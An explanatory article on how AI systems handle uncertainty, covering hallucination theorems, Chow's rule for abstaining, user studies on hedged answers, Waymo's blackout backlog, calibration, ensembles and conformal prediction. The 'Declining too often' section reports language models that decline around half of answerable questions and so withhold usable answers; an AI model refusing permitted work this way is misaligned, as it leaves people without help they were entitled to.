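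### What each remedy can supply

More training text helps most with anything that follows a pattern. OpenAI points out that large models rarely misspell words or leave brackets unclosed, because the rules for both recur throughout their training text. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so more text helps with them only by containing more of them, and progress is slow where a large share of the facts are rare.

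Step-by-step reasoning helps when the answer follows from information the model already has. Kelly and colleagues compared models at low and high *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much text a model works through before it answers. At high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the strict 16-answer measure rose from 63.1% to 80.5%. Its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks. A model that has misread a picture probably gains little by reasoning longer. The benefit also varies between models. GPT-6 Astra scored only 2.5 points lower at low effort than at high effort, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored at least 18 points lower.

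Reasoning alone can remove some uncertainty in mathematics. Kelly and colleagues mention a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers. Nobody knew whether the conjecture was true, but settling it required no new observation of the world. Reasoning cannot establish a stranger's birthday in this way.

Web search supplies recorded facts that the model never learned or has forgotten. With search, a model can look up who governs Pennsylvania now, and it can read the answers to many questions instead of having to remember them. AA-Omniscience scores therefore understate what a model can do with a search engine. But search works only if the model decides to use it and finds the right page, and if that page is correct. Jackson and colleagues argue that models with little knowledge search less efficiently, because they may not understand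 the context or the acronyms in a question. They also warn that a poorly calibrated model may search when it doesn't need to and fail to search when it does. Outdated facts probably lead to missed searches, because a model that confidently remembers the previous governor has no obvious reason to look up the current one.

Some questions defeat all of these remedies:

| Kind of question | Example | What would settle it |
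|---|---|---|
| Chance outcome | Which of two identical radioactive atoms will decay first? | Only the event itself |
| Future event | Who will win an election ten years from now? | Waiting |
| Fact recorded nowhere | What did a particular stranger eat for lunch on 3 May 1987? | A witness, if one remembers |
| Ill-posed question | When does the bank close? | Asking which bank |

Better models can reduce the uncertainty in some of these cases. A good forecaster can often give one candidate an 80% chance when a poor forecaster can only give 50%, and a chatbot that knows the user's city may guess the right bank. The question about the lunch has a definite answer, so uncertainty about it is epistemic, but the information that would remove that uncertainty may no longer exist.

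OpenAI concludes that accuracy will never reach 100%, whatever a model's size or its ability to search and reason. That seems right for questions in general, though it leaves open how many questions models will never answer correctly. OpenAI also notes that some models already get nearly everything right on simple tests whose answers are all on record.

### Are errors inevitable?

Several researchers have tried to prove that language models must make false statements however good they become. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli published the best-known theorem in 2024. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a slightly stronger version: there is a possible world, meaning a complete set of correct answers, in which every computable model errs on infinitely many inputs. A model is computable if a program can produce its outputs,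 which is true of any model that runs on a computer.

The proof is a *diagonal argument*, which builds a world to contradict every model on a list:

1. Every program is a finite piece of text, so we can put all possible models in one numbered list.
2. We assign each possible question to a model on the list, in such a way that every model gets infinitely many questions.
3. For each question, we declare every answer correct except the one that its assigned model gives.

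Each model is then wrong on all the questions assigned to it. Better training can't prevent this, because the list already includes every model that training could produce.

The theorem is sound, but it proves less than its fame suggests. Its proof constructs a world specifically to make the models fail, and we have no reason to think that ours is like it. The proof also treats "I don't know" like any other answer, so a model that gives this reply to one of its assigned questions counts as wrong. Bowen Xu objects to this in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025). Xu adds that real inputs have a limited length, so there are finitely many of them, and a large enough training set could in theory contain them all. This is impossible in practice, because even with only 26 letters and a space there are about 10^143 possible inputs of 100 characters.

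Suzuki and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it has practical consequences, because an infinite set of questions can be extremely rare. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answered the first 20 questions correctly and the infinitely many others incorrectly would make an error only about once in a million times.

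They then prove that with enough data, a model's error rate can get as close to zero as we like, whatever the correct answers are and however often people ask each question. The model in the proof memorises its training answers, so its error rate shrinks towards zero along with the missing mass as the training set grows. The proof assumes that the training answers are right, that new questions come from the same distribution as the old ones, and that correct answers don't change.

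It also requires an impractical amount of data. For a 27-character alphabet and questions that rarely exceed 20 characters, the formula gives more than 10^30 examples. Suzuki and colleagues don't claim that real models need this many, since language has patterns that a memoriser ignores. But they show that without assumptions about such patterns, no method could manage with much less data in the worst case, which is similar to the lesson from Wolpert's theorem.

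They seem to be right in their main conclusion that a chatbot invents facts because of its data or training, and that the diagonal argument doesn't explain these errors. But developers can't rely on the optimistic proof either, because data are always finite and the world keeps changing, so the proof's conditions don't hold.

OpenAI argues more simply that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This is consistent with its view that accuracy will never reach 100%, since a model can still honestly say "I don't know" when a question is unanswerable. It is also consistent with the 2024 theorem, which applies only if "I don't know" can count as an error.

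A model that always abstains never errs, but it is useless. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, therefore asks how many questions a system can answer if it must never be wrong. He applies a classical result from the theory of computation, which a standard example makes clear. Imagine a system that receives the text of any program and predicts whether the program will print "yes" or "no". It may abstain, but it must always give some reply within a finite time. Now somebody writes a program that contains a copy of the system, asks it about the program's own text, and does the following:

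- If the system replies "yes", the program prints "no".
- If the system replies "no" or abstains, the program prints "yes".

The system is therefore wrong whether it replies "yes" or "no". If it abstains, it makes no error. But the program then prints "yes", so the question had a definite answer that the system didn't give. Anyone could have found that answer by running the program.

Imamura's own example concerns statements in any consistent mathematical theory that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. No computable system that always replies can answer "yes" to every statement the theory proves and "no" to every statement it refutes. If such a system never errs, it must abstain on some statements that the theory settles. There must be infinitely many of these, because programmers could add a finite number of missing answers by hand.

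The limit disappears if the system can run forever, because it can then search through all possible proofs until it finds one that settles the statement. But it will never stop on a statement that the theory leaves open. The limit also doesn't apply to some simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. Imamura notes that this is a worst-case result. It doesn't establish how often a chatbot would have to abstain on the questions people ask, and the share could be tiny.

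These mathematical results are compatible because they set different requirements. In the 2024 theorem, a model must give an acceptable answer to every input, even in the worst possible world. Suzuki and colleagues require only that errors be rare in a stable world, and Imamura allows no errors but lets the model leave questions unanswered. OpenAI's claim is consistent with all three results, provided that we accept some unanswered questions.

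Bowen Xu challenges OpenAI more directly. He sets aside errors from outdated facts, and he thinks developers can correct errors in recalling the training data. But he considers false generalisation inevitable, where a model extends a pattern to a new case in which it doesn't hold. A model could avoid this by answering only what it has memorised, but then it would be little more than a database. If it had learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself, it would still have to decline to double 1. Training a second model to catch the first one's errors doesn't help either, because the second model has also learned from limited examples and will also meet cases unlike them.

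The two positions are closer than they seem. OpenAI is right that a model could avoid any particular false statement by declining to answer. But, as Xu correctly argues, a model useful enough to answer new questions must decide which ones to decline, and it does so by generalising from past cases. His argument doesn't show that these decisions must often be wrong. Even a detector that missed one error in a thousand, which most users would find very useful, would be fallible in his sense.

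## Why should a system say when it is guessing?

Whether a model should decline a doubtful question depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### Chow's rule

Chow published the standard rule for this decision in 1970. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and passing the case to someone else costs d. If the model's answer has a probability p of being wrong, answering costs p on average and passing the case on costs d. The model should therefore answer only when

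p < d.

A model that can refer a case instead of answering should answer only when the expected loss from answering is smaller than the loss from referring. No other policy has a lower average loss, because this one takes the better option in every case. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as a referral, the model should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 1/20, which means it is more than 95% sure.

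The rule doesn't require exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes/no question with d = 0.2. The model should answer if either option has more than an 80% chance of being right, whether that chance is 88% or 96%. If d is above 1/2, the model should answer every yes/no question, since the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time.

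Suppose a program reads 1,000 eye scans. It is 99% sure of its answer on 900 of them and 60% sure on the other 100, and it is right about as often as those figures imply. It will then make about 9 errors on the first group and 40 on the second. Suppose also that each error costs 100 and each referral to a specialist costs 5.

| Policy | Cost of errors | Cost of referrals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
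| Answer all 1,000 | 4,900 | 0 | 4,900 |
| Refer all 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Refer 100 at random | 4,410 | 500 | 4,910 |
| Refer the 100 doubtful scans | 900 | 500 | 1,400 |

Referring the doubtful scans cuts the total by more than 70%. Referring the same number at random does not reduce it, so the whole benefit comes from knowing which answers are doubtful.

A warning is useful only if somebody can act on it to get a better result. The table assumes that the specialist is always right. If the specialist misreads one in ten of the doubtful scans, the cost of each referral rises to 15 and the total to 2,400, still less than half the cost of answering everything. But if the specialist does no better on these scans than the program, each referral costs 45, while letting the program answer costs 40.

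### When the confidence figures are wrong

Suppose the program reports 99% confidence on the 900 scans but is right on only 90% of them. Under Chow's rule it still answers, so it makes 90 errors on those scans, and the total cost is 9,500, nearly twice the cost of referring every patient. Underconfidence also raises the cost. If the program reports 90% confidence on the 900 scans but is right on 99% of them, it refers all 1,000 scans and the clinic pays 5,000 instead of 1,400.

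*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow derived the rule by assuming that the true probabilities are known. The paper cites Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are badly off. They proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer.

For the rule to work as intended, the program's confidence figures must be calibrated, and they must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A program that reported its overall accuracy, 95.1%, as its confidence on every scan would be calibrated but would never refer anyone.

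Language models often fail on both counts when they rate their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. They were also more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own rather than the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when they were presented as the user's and as high as 60% when presented as the model's. A clinic that applied Chow's rule to such figures would refer the wrong cases. Other ways of estimating confidence can do better.

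### What readers do with a warning

The reader usually decides whether to accept a chatbot's answer or check it. CSET's *Key Takeaways for “Key Concepts in AI Safety”*, a summary of Rudner and Toner's brief, argues that good confidence estimates can keep people from relying too heavily on AI. Experiments only partly support this claim.

Readers are poor judges of a chatbot's answers when nothing warns them that it may be guessing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people 40 questions each, with a language model's answers and, in most cases, its explanations. The participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right, without seeing the probabilities the model had assigned.

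For GPT-3.5, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 10 percentage points for the model's own probabilities and 26 points for the readers' estimates, mainly because readers trusted the model too much. The difference was much smaller for a version of GPT-4o that answered trivia questions, with gaps of 14 points for the model and 17 for the readers. But with all three models in the study, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated a random right answer above a random wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 75–78% for the models' own probabilities. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors.

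Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write answers that opened with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They kept only the ratings for which the phrase matched the model's internal probability. For GPT-3.5, this cut the readers' calibration gap from 26 points to 15, and readers ranked right answers above wrong ones 69% of the time. The team chose the cut-offs between the three phrases using the same data, which makes the result look better than it should. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the figures were 20 points and 65%, still better than without the phrases.

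However, the readers' own answers to the questions did not improve. Most of the readers lacked specialist knowledge. When they overruled the model's usual answers, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

People who can look things up may benefit more from a warning. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes/no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the questions. In two groups, half of the AI's answers opened with a phrase that signals doubt.

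| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half with hedges like "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| Half with hedges like "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |

The first-person hedge recovered most of the accuracy that people lost by seeing the AI's answers. The impersonal hedge had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The AI lowered accuracy partly because people used it in place of their own research. Participants without the AI searched the web for about 93% of the questions, while those who saw its answers without hedges searched for 19%. In the first-person group, people searched more often when an answer had a hedge (34%) than when it didn't (23%).

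Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The benefit therefore came from general caution, which helps when a system is wrong half the time. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, random hedging helps only if the AI is wrong on more than about a quarter of the questions. These differences are rough, but they suggest that a highly accurate system would have to hedge mainly on the answers most likely to be wrong for its hedges to help.

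The first-person group still accepted 48% of the wrong answers that opened with a hedge. They were also less willing to use the system again, scoring 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges. A company that wants people to keep using its product therefore has a reason to leave hedges out.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Few developers would guess that "fairly sure" inspires more trust than "pretty sure". That 16-point gap could be partly chance, because the percentages are all multiples of four and so may each come from as few as 25 judgements. The gap between "not sure" and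 "certain" is far too large to be explained by chance.

More detailed warnings are not necessarily better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, with answers from GPT-4o-mini that were right half the time. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest.

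None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without them and between 61.7% and 64.8% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. The word shading made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time instead of 67.4%. The step-by-step scores reduced checking: people clicked on sources for about 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores gave people enough to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. But the scores were the model's actual confidence figures, not selected for quality, and the team notes that such figures are often too high. Detailed but unreliable scores can apparently discourage the checking that a warning is supposed to prompt.

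Commercial chatbots still leave out warnings that their users need. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. It scored them partly on whether they communicated uncertainty and recognised when their information might be out of date. According to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive political questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

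Full Fact found that a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, which it could see because it asked every day. Somebody who asks once about their right to a benefit gets one answer, and without a caveat they can't tell whether it is a good one.

### Declining too often

A system can avoid errors by declining so often that it is of little use. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 language models from 2024 and 2025 on randomly chosen subjects from Wikidata, a large public database. For each question, a model had to give a short overview of a subject, such as a person, company or painting, including three particular facts. GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of the questions, and GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half. GPT-5 declined only 10% and had the highest accuracy score of the 25 models.

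A high abstention rate isn't a fault in itself. The small models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a description that fitted the subject for 38.8% of the questions. Llama declined to answer 31% and gave a description that didn't fit for 30%, while Gemma declined under 3% and gave one that didn't fit for 59%. Llama's abstentions seem to have replaced false answers rather than good ones.

For GPT-5-mini the trade looks less favourable. We can compare it with GPT-4.1-mini, an older model from the same company that answered nearly everything. These are the results per 100 questions, worked out from the published rates:

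| | Declined | Description fitted the subject | Description didn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 78 | 22 |

Suppose GPT-5-mini would have done as well as the older model if it had answered every question. Its 50 abstentions then prevented about 18 bad answers (36%) and withheld about 32 usable ones. By Chow's rule, abstaining was right only if a bad answer does at least 2.8 times as much harm as no answer. That is surely true for questions about drug doses and probably false for a pub quiz. The comparison is rough, because the two models may not know the same things, and even the descriptions that fitted often got some of the three facts wrong.

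The benchmark's accuracy score doesn't settle the matter, because it gives one point out of three for declining. A model that declined every question would get about 33%, a higher score than six of the 25 models. Robertson and colleagues recommend that models that decline at least tell users where to find reliable information. Under Chow's rule, this guidance lowers d, the penalty for declining, so a model can decline more often without becoming less useful.

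### When the requests for help pile up

Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for referring a case to a person instead of deciding it. In practice, referrals do more harm when many arrive together, because the people handling them fall behind.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. It also acknowledges that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and that the delays added to the congestion.

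The company gave more detail in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The first lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests began to rise well above normal. Waymo had designed the cars to wait for a reply, so some stood at dark intersections. The company suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., according to Waymo (2026), the 829 cars that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some of these had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. After more than 96% of all the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car after the rest.

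The stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority. SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis seems to be the number of stops, not cars. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news outlet, reports that city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The outlet also reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

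Queueing theory can explain why such a system copes for hours and then fails quickly. In the simplest model, requests arrive at random and one assistant needs a minute on average to handle each. The average time from request to reply is then

1 / (1 − load) minutes,

where the load is the share of the assistant's time that the requests take up. The wait is two minutes at 50% load and ten minutes at 90%. If requests arrive faster than the assistant can handle them, the backlog keeps growing. A team of 70 can run closer to its limit before delays appear, but it falls behind in the same way once demand exceeds that limit.

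The 100 doubtful scans in the earlier example can reach the specialist over several weeks. But a power cut makes hundreds of cars uncertain on the same evening, so a team large enough for a normal day can be far too small. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

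Because the requests had a common cause, a single piece of information could have answered many of them. Waymo has since built a system that marks a region as blacked out, so that cars there can ask less often. Another new system alerts staff when requests about dark lights spike. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days and is now adapting them to a larger fleet. By Chow's rule, fewer checks make sense if the cars seldom make mistakes at dark lights. The case for fewer checks is stronger when replies take several minutes, because a car waiting in an intersection can endanger people.

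## How can a system tell that it is guessing?

To apply Chow's rule, a system needs to estimate the chance that each answer is wrong. A classifier already computes something close to this, so the simplest methods start with its output scores.

### Output scores and temperature

For each possible answer, a classifier computes a raw score called a *logit*, which can be any positive or negative number. A formula called *softmax* turns the K logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities:

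p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

The exponentials are always positive, and dividing by their total makes the results add up to one. If an eye program gives "healthy", "diabetic damage" and "macular degeneration" logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. Only the differences between the logits matter. Logits of −6, −8 and −9 produce the same probabilities, so softmax discards any hint in their low values that none of the answers fits.

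Training tends to make these probabilities too extreme. The usual loss for one example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. This loss falls from 0.105 at 90% confidence to 0.010 at 99% and 0.001 at 99.9%, so a network that already labels every training photograph correctly can keep lowering its loss by spreading its logits further apart. It then becomes very confident on new photographs too, although it mislabels some of them.

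Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured the gap between networks' confidence and their accuracy. They sorted each network's answers into 15 groups by confidence and averaged the groups' gaps, giving larger groups more weight, to get the *expected calibration error*. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, this error was 4.85% for LeNet, a five-layer network of a 1998 design, and 16.53% for a more accurate 110-layer network of a 2016 design. During one training run, the share of wrong labels on test photographs fell from 29% to 27% while the loss got worse, which means the network's probabilities were getting worse even as its labels improved.

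Neural networks are not inherently overconfident. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note that later networks are often better calibrated from the start than the ones in these older experiments.

Guo and colleagues' remedy, *temperature scaling*, takes four steps:

1. Train the network and freeze its weights.
2. Collect a *calibration set*, which consists of labelled examples that the network did not train on.
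3. Divide all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax.
4. Choose the T that gives the lowest average loss on the calibration set.

With T = 2, the eye program's logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and its probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%. The order of the answers never changes, so accuracy stays the same. These are some of the calibration errors that Guo and colleagues measured:

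| Network and task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 110-layer ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ResNet-50, bird species | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Small text network, Reuters news | 0.85% | 0.91% |

The Reuters network had little error to remove. On CIFAR-100, a more flexible correction with over 10,000 adjustable numbers raised the ResNet's error to 25.49% because it fitted the 5,000 calibration photographs too closely.

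In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace the idea back to a 1958 test of calibration by the statistician David Cox. They also warn that if the network labels the whole calibration set correctly, the best temperature is zero, which would make the network completely certain of every answer. This can easily happen with a small calibration set, and a simple safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

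Better calibration can save money under Chow's rule. In the earlier example, an eye program reported 99% confidence on 900 scans but was right on only 90% of them, and the total cost was 9,500. A temperature of about 2.1 lowers the reported confidence from 99% to 90%, which is below the clinic's 95% threshold, so the program now refers all 1,000 scans, at a total cost of 5,000.

Temperature scaling can't reduce the loss further, because it doesn't reveal which 90 of the 900 answers are wrong. For a yes/no question, it doesn't change how the scans rank from most to least doubtful. A single temperature may also be wrong for some cases. A temperature of 2.1 turns 60% into 55%, so if the program was well calibrated on the 100 doubtful scans, it is now slightly underconfident about them. The correction also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

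### Disagreement between models

An ensemble can help show whether a 50% output reflects an ambiguous scan or a gap in the training data. Developers train several copies of a network, often five, from different random starting weights and average their probabilities. They assume that the copies will agree where the training data determine the output and disagree where the data don't.

The standard measure of disagreement uses *entropy*, which for a yes/no question is

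H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is one bit when p is 50%, and zero when p is 0% or 100%. The split of total uncertainty described earlier then gives the disagreement among M models:

disagreement = H(average of p₁, …, p_M) − average of H(p₁), …, H(p_M).

The table applies this to two models that each give a scan a chance of disease. The last three columns are in bits.

| Model A | Model B | Average | Total uncertainty | Models' own uncertainty | Disagreement |
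|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 99% | 1% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

The first two rows have the same average but call for different responses. If both models give 50%, more scans of the same kind probably won't help, but a sharper image or a blood test might. If they give 99% and 1%, they have learned definite but conflicting rules, so more training examples like this scan should show which rule is right.

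*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* uses this measure, with five models, to decide which ultrasound images need a doctor's review. The 2026 study calibrates each model first, which matters because overconfidence inflates the measured disagreement. If calibration changes two models' predictions from 99% and 1% to 90% and 10%, their disagreement falls from 0.92 bits to 0.53. The study treats the score as a proxy for missing knowledge, not as a complete separation of epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

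If a system only has to decide whether to answer, disagreement may not be the right measure. In both of the first two rows, an answer has a 50% chance of being wrong, so Chow's rule treats them alike. Dietterich describes a 2017 experiment in which Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two ways of choosing which image labels a network should withhold. The network's top probability was a better guide than the spread of its predictions under random changes to the network. By withholding about 15% of its answers, the system cut its error rate to 5%, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among its top five guesses.

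Gillis and Trappenberg describe ensembles as the standard that other methods have to match, though their advantage shrinks once the individual models are properly calibrated. Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one, which can be impractical for large models. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that disagreement among the networks comes only from their random starting points, so it cannot reveal an error they all share.

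Noisy data is also a problem. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites work by Tomov and colleagues, who found that existing estimates of disagreement did little better than chance when outcomes were substantially random. This is a serious limitation in medicine, where patients with similar scans often have different outcomes.

### Uncertainty in the weights

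Bayesian methods replace the handful of trained copies with every possible setting of the network's weights. Each setting starts with a *prior* plausibility. The training data then raise the plausibility of settings that predict them well and lower that of the others, which gives the *posterior* plausibility p(w | D) of weights w given data D. The prediction for a new input x is the average over all settings, weighted by this plausibility:

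p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

Suppose that in the clinic where one symptom decides the diagnosis, the training data have left three equally plausible rules. If two of them predict that a new patient has the disease, the predicted probability of disease is 67%. Each rule gives a definite answer, so all 0.92 bits of uncertainty come from disagreement between the rules. Learning this patient's diagnosis would eliminate at least one rule.

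Nobody can compute the average exactly for a network with millions of weights. A popular shortcut, *Monte Carlo dropout*, runs the same network perhaps 50 times, each time with a random selection of its units switched off, and measures how much the predictions vary. It needs only one trained network, but it tends to underestimate uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that such shortcuts explore small variations on one solution, while separately trained networks can reach quite different solutions that fit the data equally well.

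In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, a preprint from October, Edeling and Coveney (2026) propose a shortcut for estimating uncertainty in a trained network. They find the few directions in which changing the weights raises the training loss most steeply, shift the weights by random amounts along them, and run the network again for each shift. The spread of the outputs gives an interval around the prediction. To decide how many directions to keep, they add them one at a time until the 90% intervals contain at least 90% of a set of held-out results.

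Three directions were enough in a test on a network with about a million weights, which predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients and other features. With the standard Bayesian formula, even 50 directions produced intervals that contained only about 60% of the results.

The two versions differ in how the amount of data affects the random shifts. In the standard formula, every new example adds evidence, so the shifts shrink as the training set grows. Edeling and Coveney use the average loss per example instead, which removes this effect. When they fitted a simple curve, their intervals were essentially the same with 1,000 training examples as with 50. The intervals contain the right share of results, but they are hard to interpret as a measure of missing knowledge, because 20 times as much data should have reduced it.

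Their third test used a small language model that writes chemical formulas one symbol at a time. Of 10,000 formulas from the original model, 8,692 described valid molecules. After random shifts to the model's weights along three directions, only 4,435 did. Edeling and Coveney present this as a test of how sensitive the model is to its weights, and leave correcting overconfident language models to future work. Highfield (2026), a co-author of Coveney's, also says in the newsletter *How Science Works* that nobody has yet shown that the method can detect a chatbot's hallucinations.

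### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns the scores of any model into a list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If a clinic wants that probability to be 90%, it can proceed as follows:

1. Take 99 scans with known diagnoses that played no part in training.
2. Give each scan an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
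3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new scan, compute 1 minus the probability of each possible diagnosis, and list every diagnosis for which the result is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. A scan with probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1% gets a single diagnosis. One with 70%, 20% and 10% gets two, and one with 40%, 35% and 25% gets all three. The doctor can tell from a long list that the model can't narrow down the answer.

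Dietterich gives an informal proof that this works, which starts by adding the new scan's error score, calculated for its true diagnosis, to the other 99. If all 100 scans are random draws from the same source, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of having a rank from 1 to 90, and in that case it is no higher than the cut-off, so the true diagnosis is on the list. With n calibration cases and a permitted failure rate of α, the cut-off is the score with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. A 90% target needs at least nine cases, because with eight the cut-off would have to be the ninth score, and there are only eight.

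The guarantee holds for any model and any shape of distribution, though a worthless model will produce lists too long to be useful. The method does require the cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, so the new scan could just as well have been any of the 100. This condition can fail if the world changes after the earlier cases are collected.

The procedure also works for forecasts of a quantity. If the 90th smallest error in 99 past temperature forecasts is 3 degrees, the forecaster reports each new prediction with a margin of plus or minus 3 degrees. This margin is the same in calm and stormy weather. More elaborate versions estimate a separate range for each case, then use the calibration errors to widen or narrow all the ranges.

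The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. The true success rate of a cut-off will typically be within about three percentage points of 90% with 99 calibration scans, and within one point with 999.

A more serious limitation is that the guarantee covers patients as a whole, not each group of them. If one patient in ten has a rare condition, and the list contains the right diagnosis for 45% of those patients and 95% of the others, the overall rate is still 90%. The guarantee also doesn't mean that short lists contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time. Suppose half of all scans get a single diagnosis, which is right for 80% of them, and the other half get a list of every possible diagnosis. The overall rate is again 90%, but a doctor who acts only on the single diagnoses will be wrong one time in five.

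### Sampling answers from a language model

At each step, a language model also uses softmax to assign a probability to every *token*, a word or piece of a word, in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Ten tokens with a probability of 90% each give about 35%, so a long answer gets a low probability even if every token had a high one. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities.

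Averaging doesn't solve the problem that many sentences can express the same answer. A model that knows the capital of France may still divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, measures uncertainty about the meaning instead of the wording. Dietterich outlines the procedure:

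1. Generate several answers to the same question at random.
2. Use a language model to check, for each pair of answers, whether each one implies the other, and group the answers that do.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy across the groups.

Suppose a model answers the question about France ten times, using the three wordings four, three and three times. If we convert these counts to probabilities, the entropy across wordings is 1.57 bits. All ten answers mean the same thing, so they form one group and the semantic entropy is zero. If the same model gives a stranger's birthday as 3 March four times, 9 June three times and 21 October three times, the entropy across wordings is again 1.57 bits. Grouping by meaning doesn't lower it, because the dates contradict each other.

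Comparing several answers to the same question assumes that a model that is guessing will vary its guesses. This method misses errors that the model repeats every time, such as naming a former governor as the current one because it learned that name from thousands of documents. It also multiplies the computation required by the number of answers.

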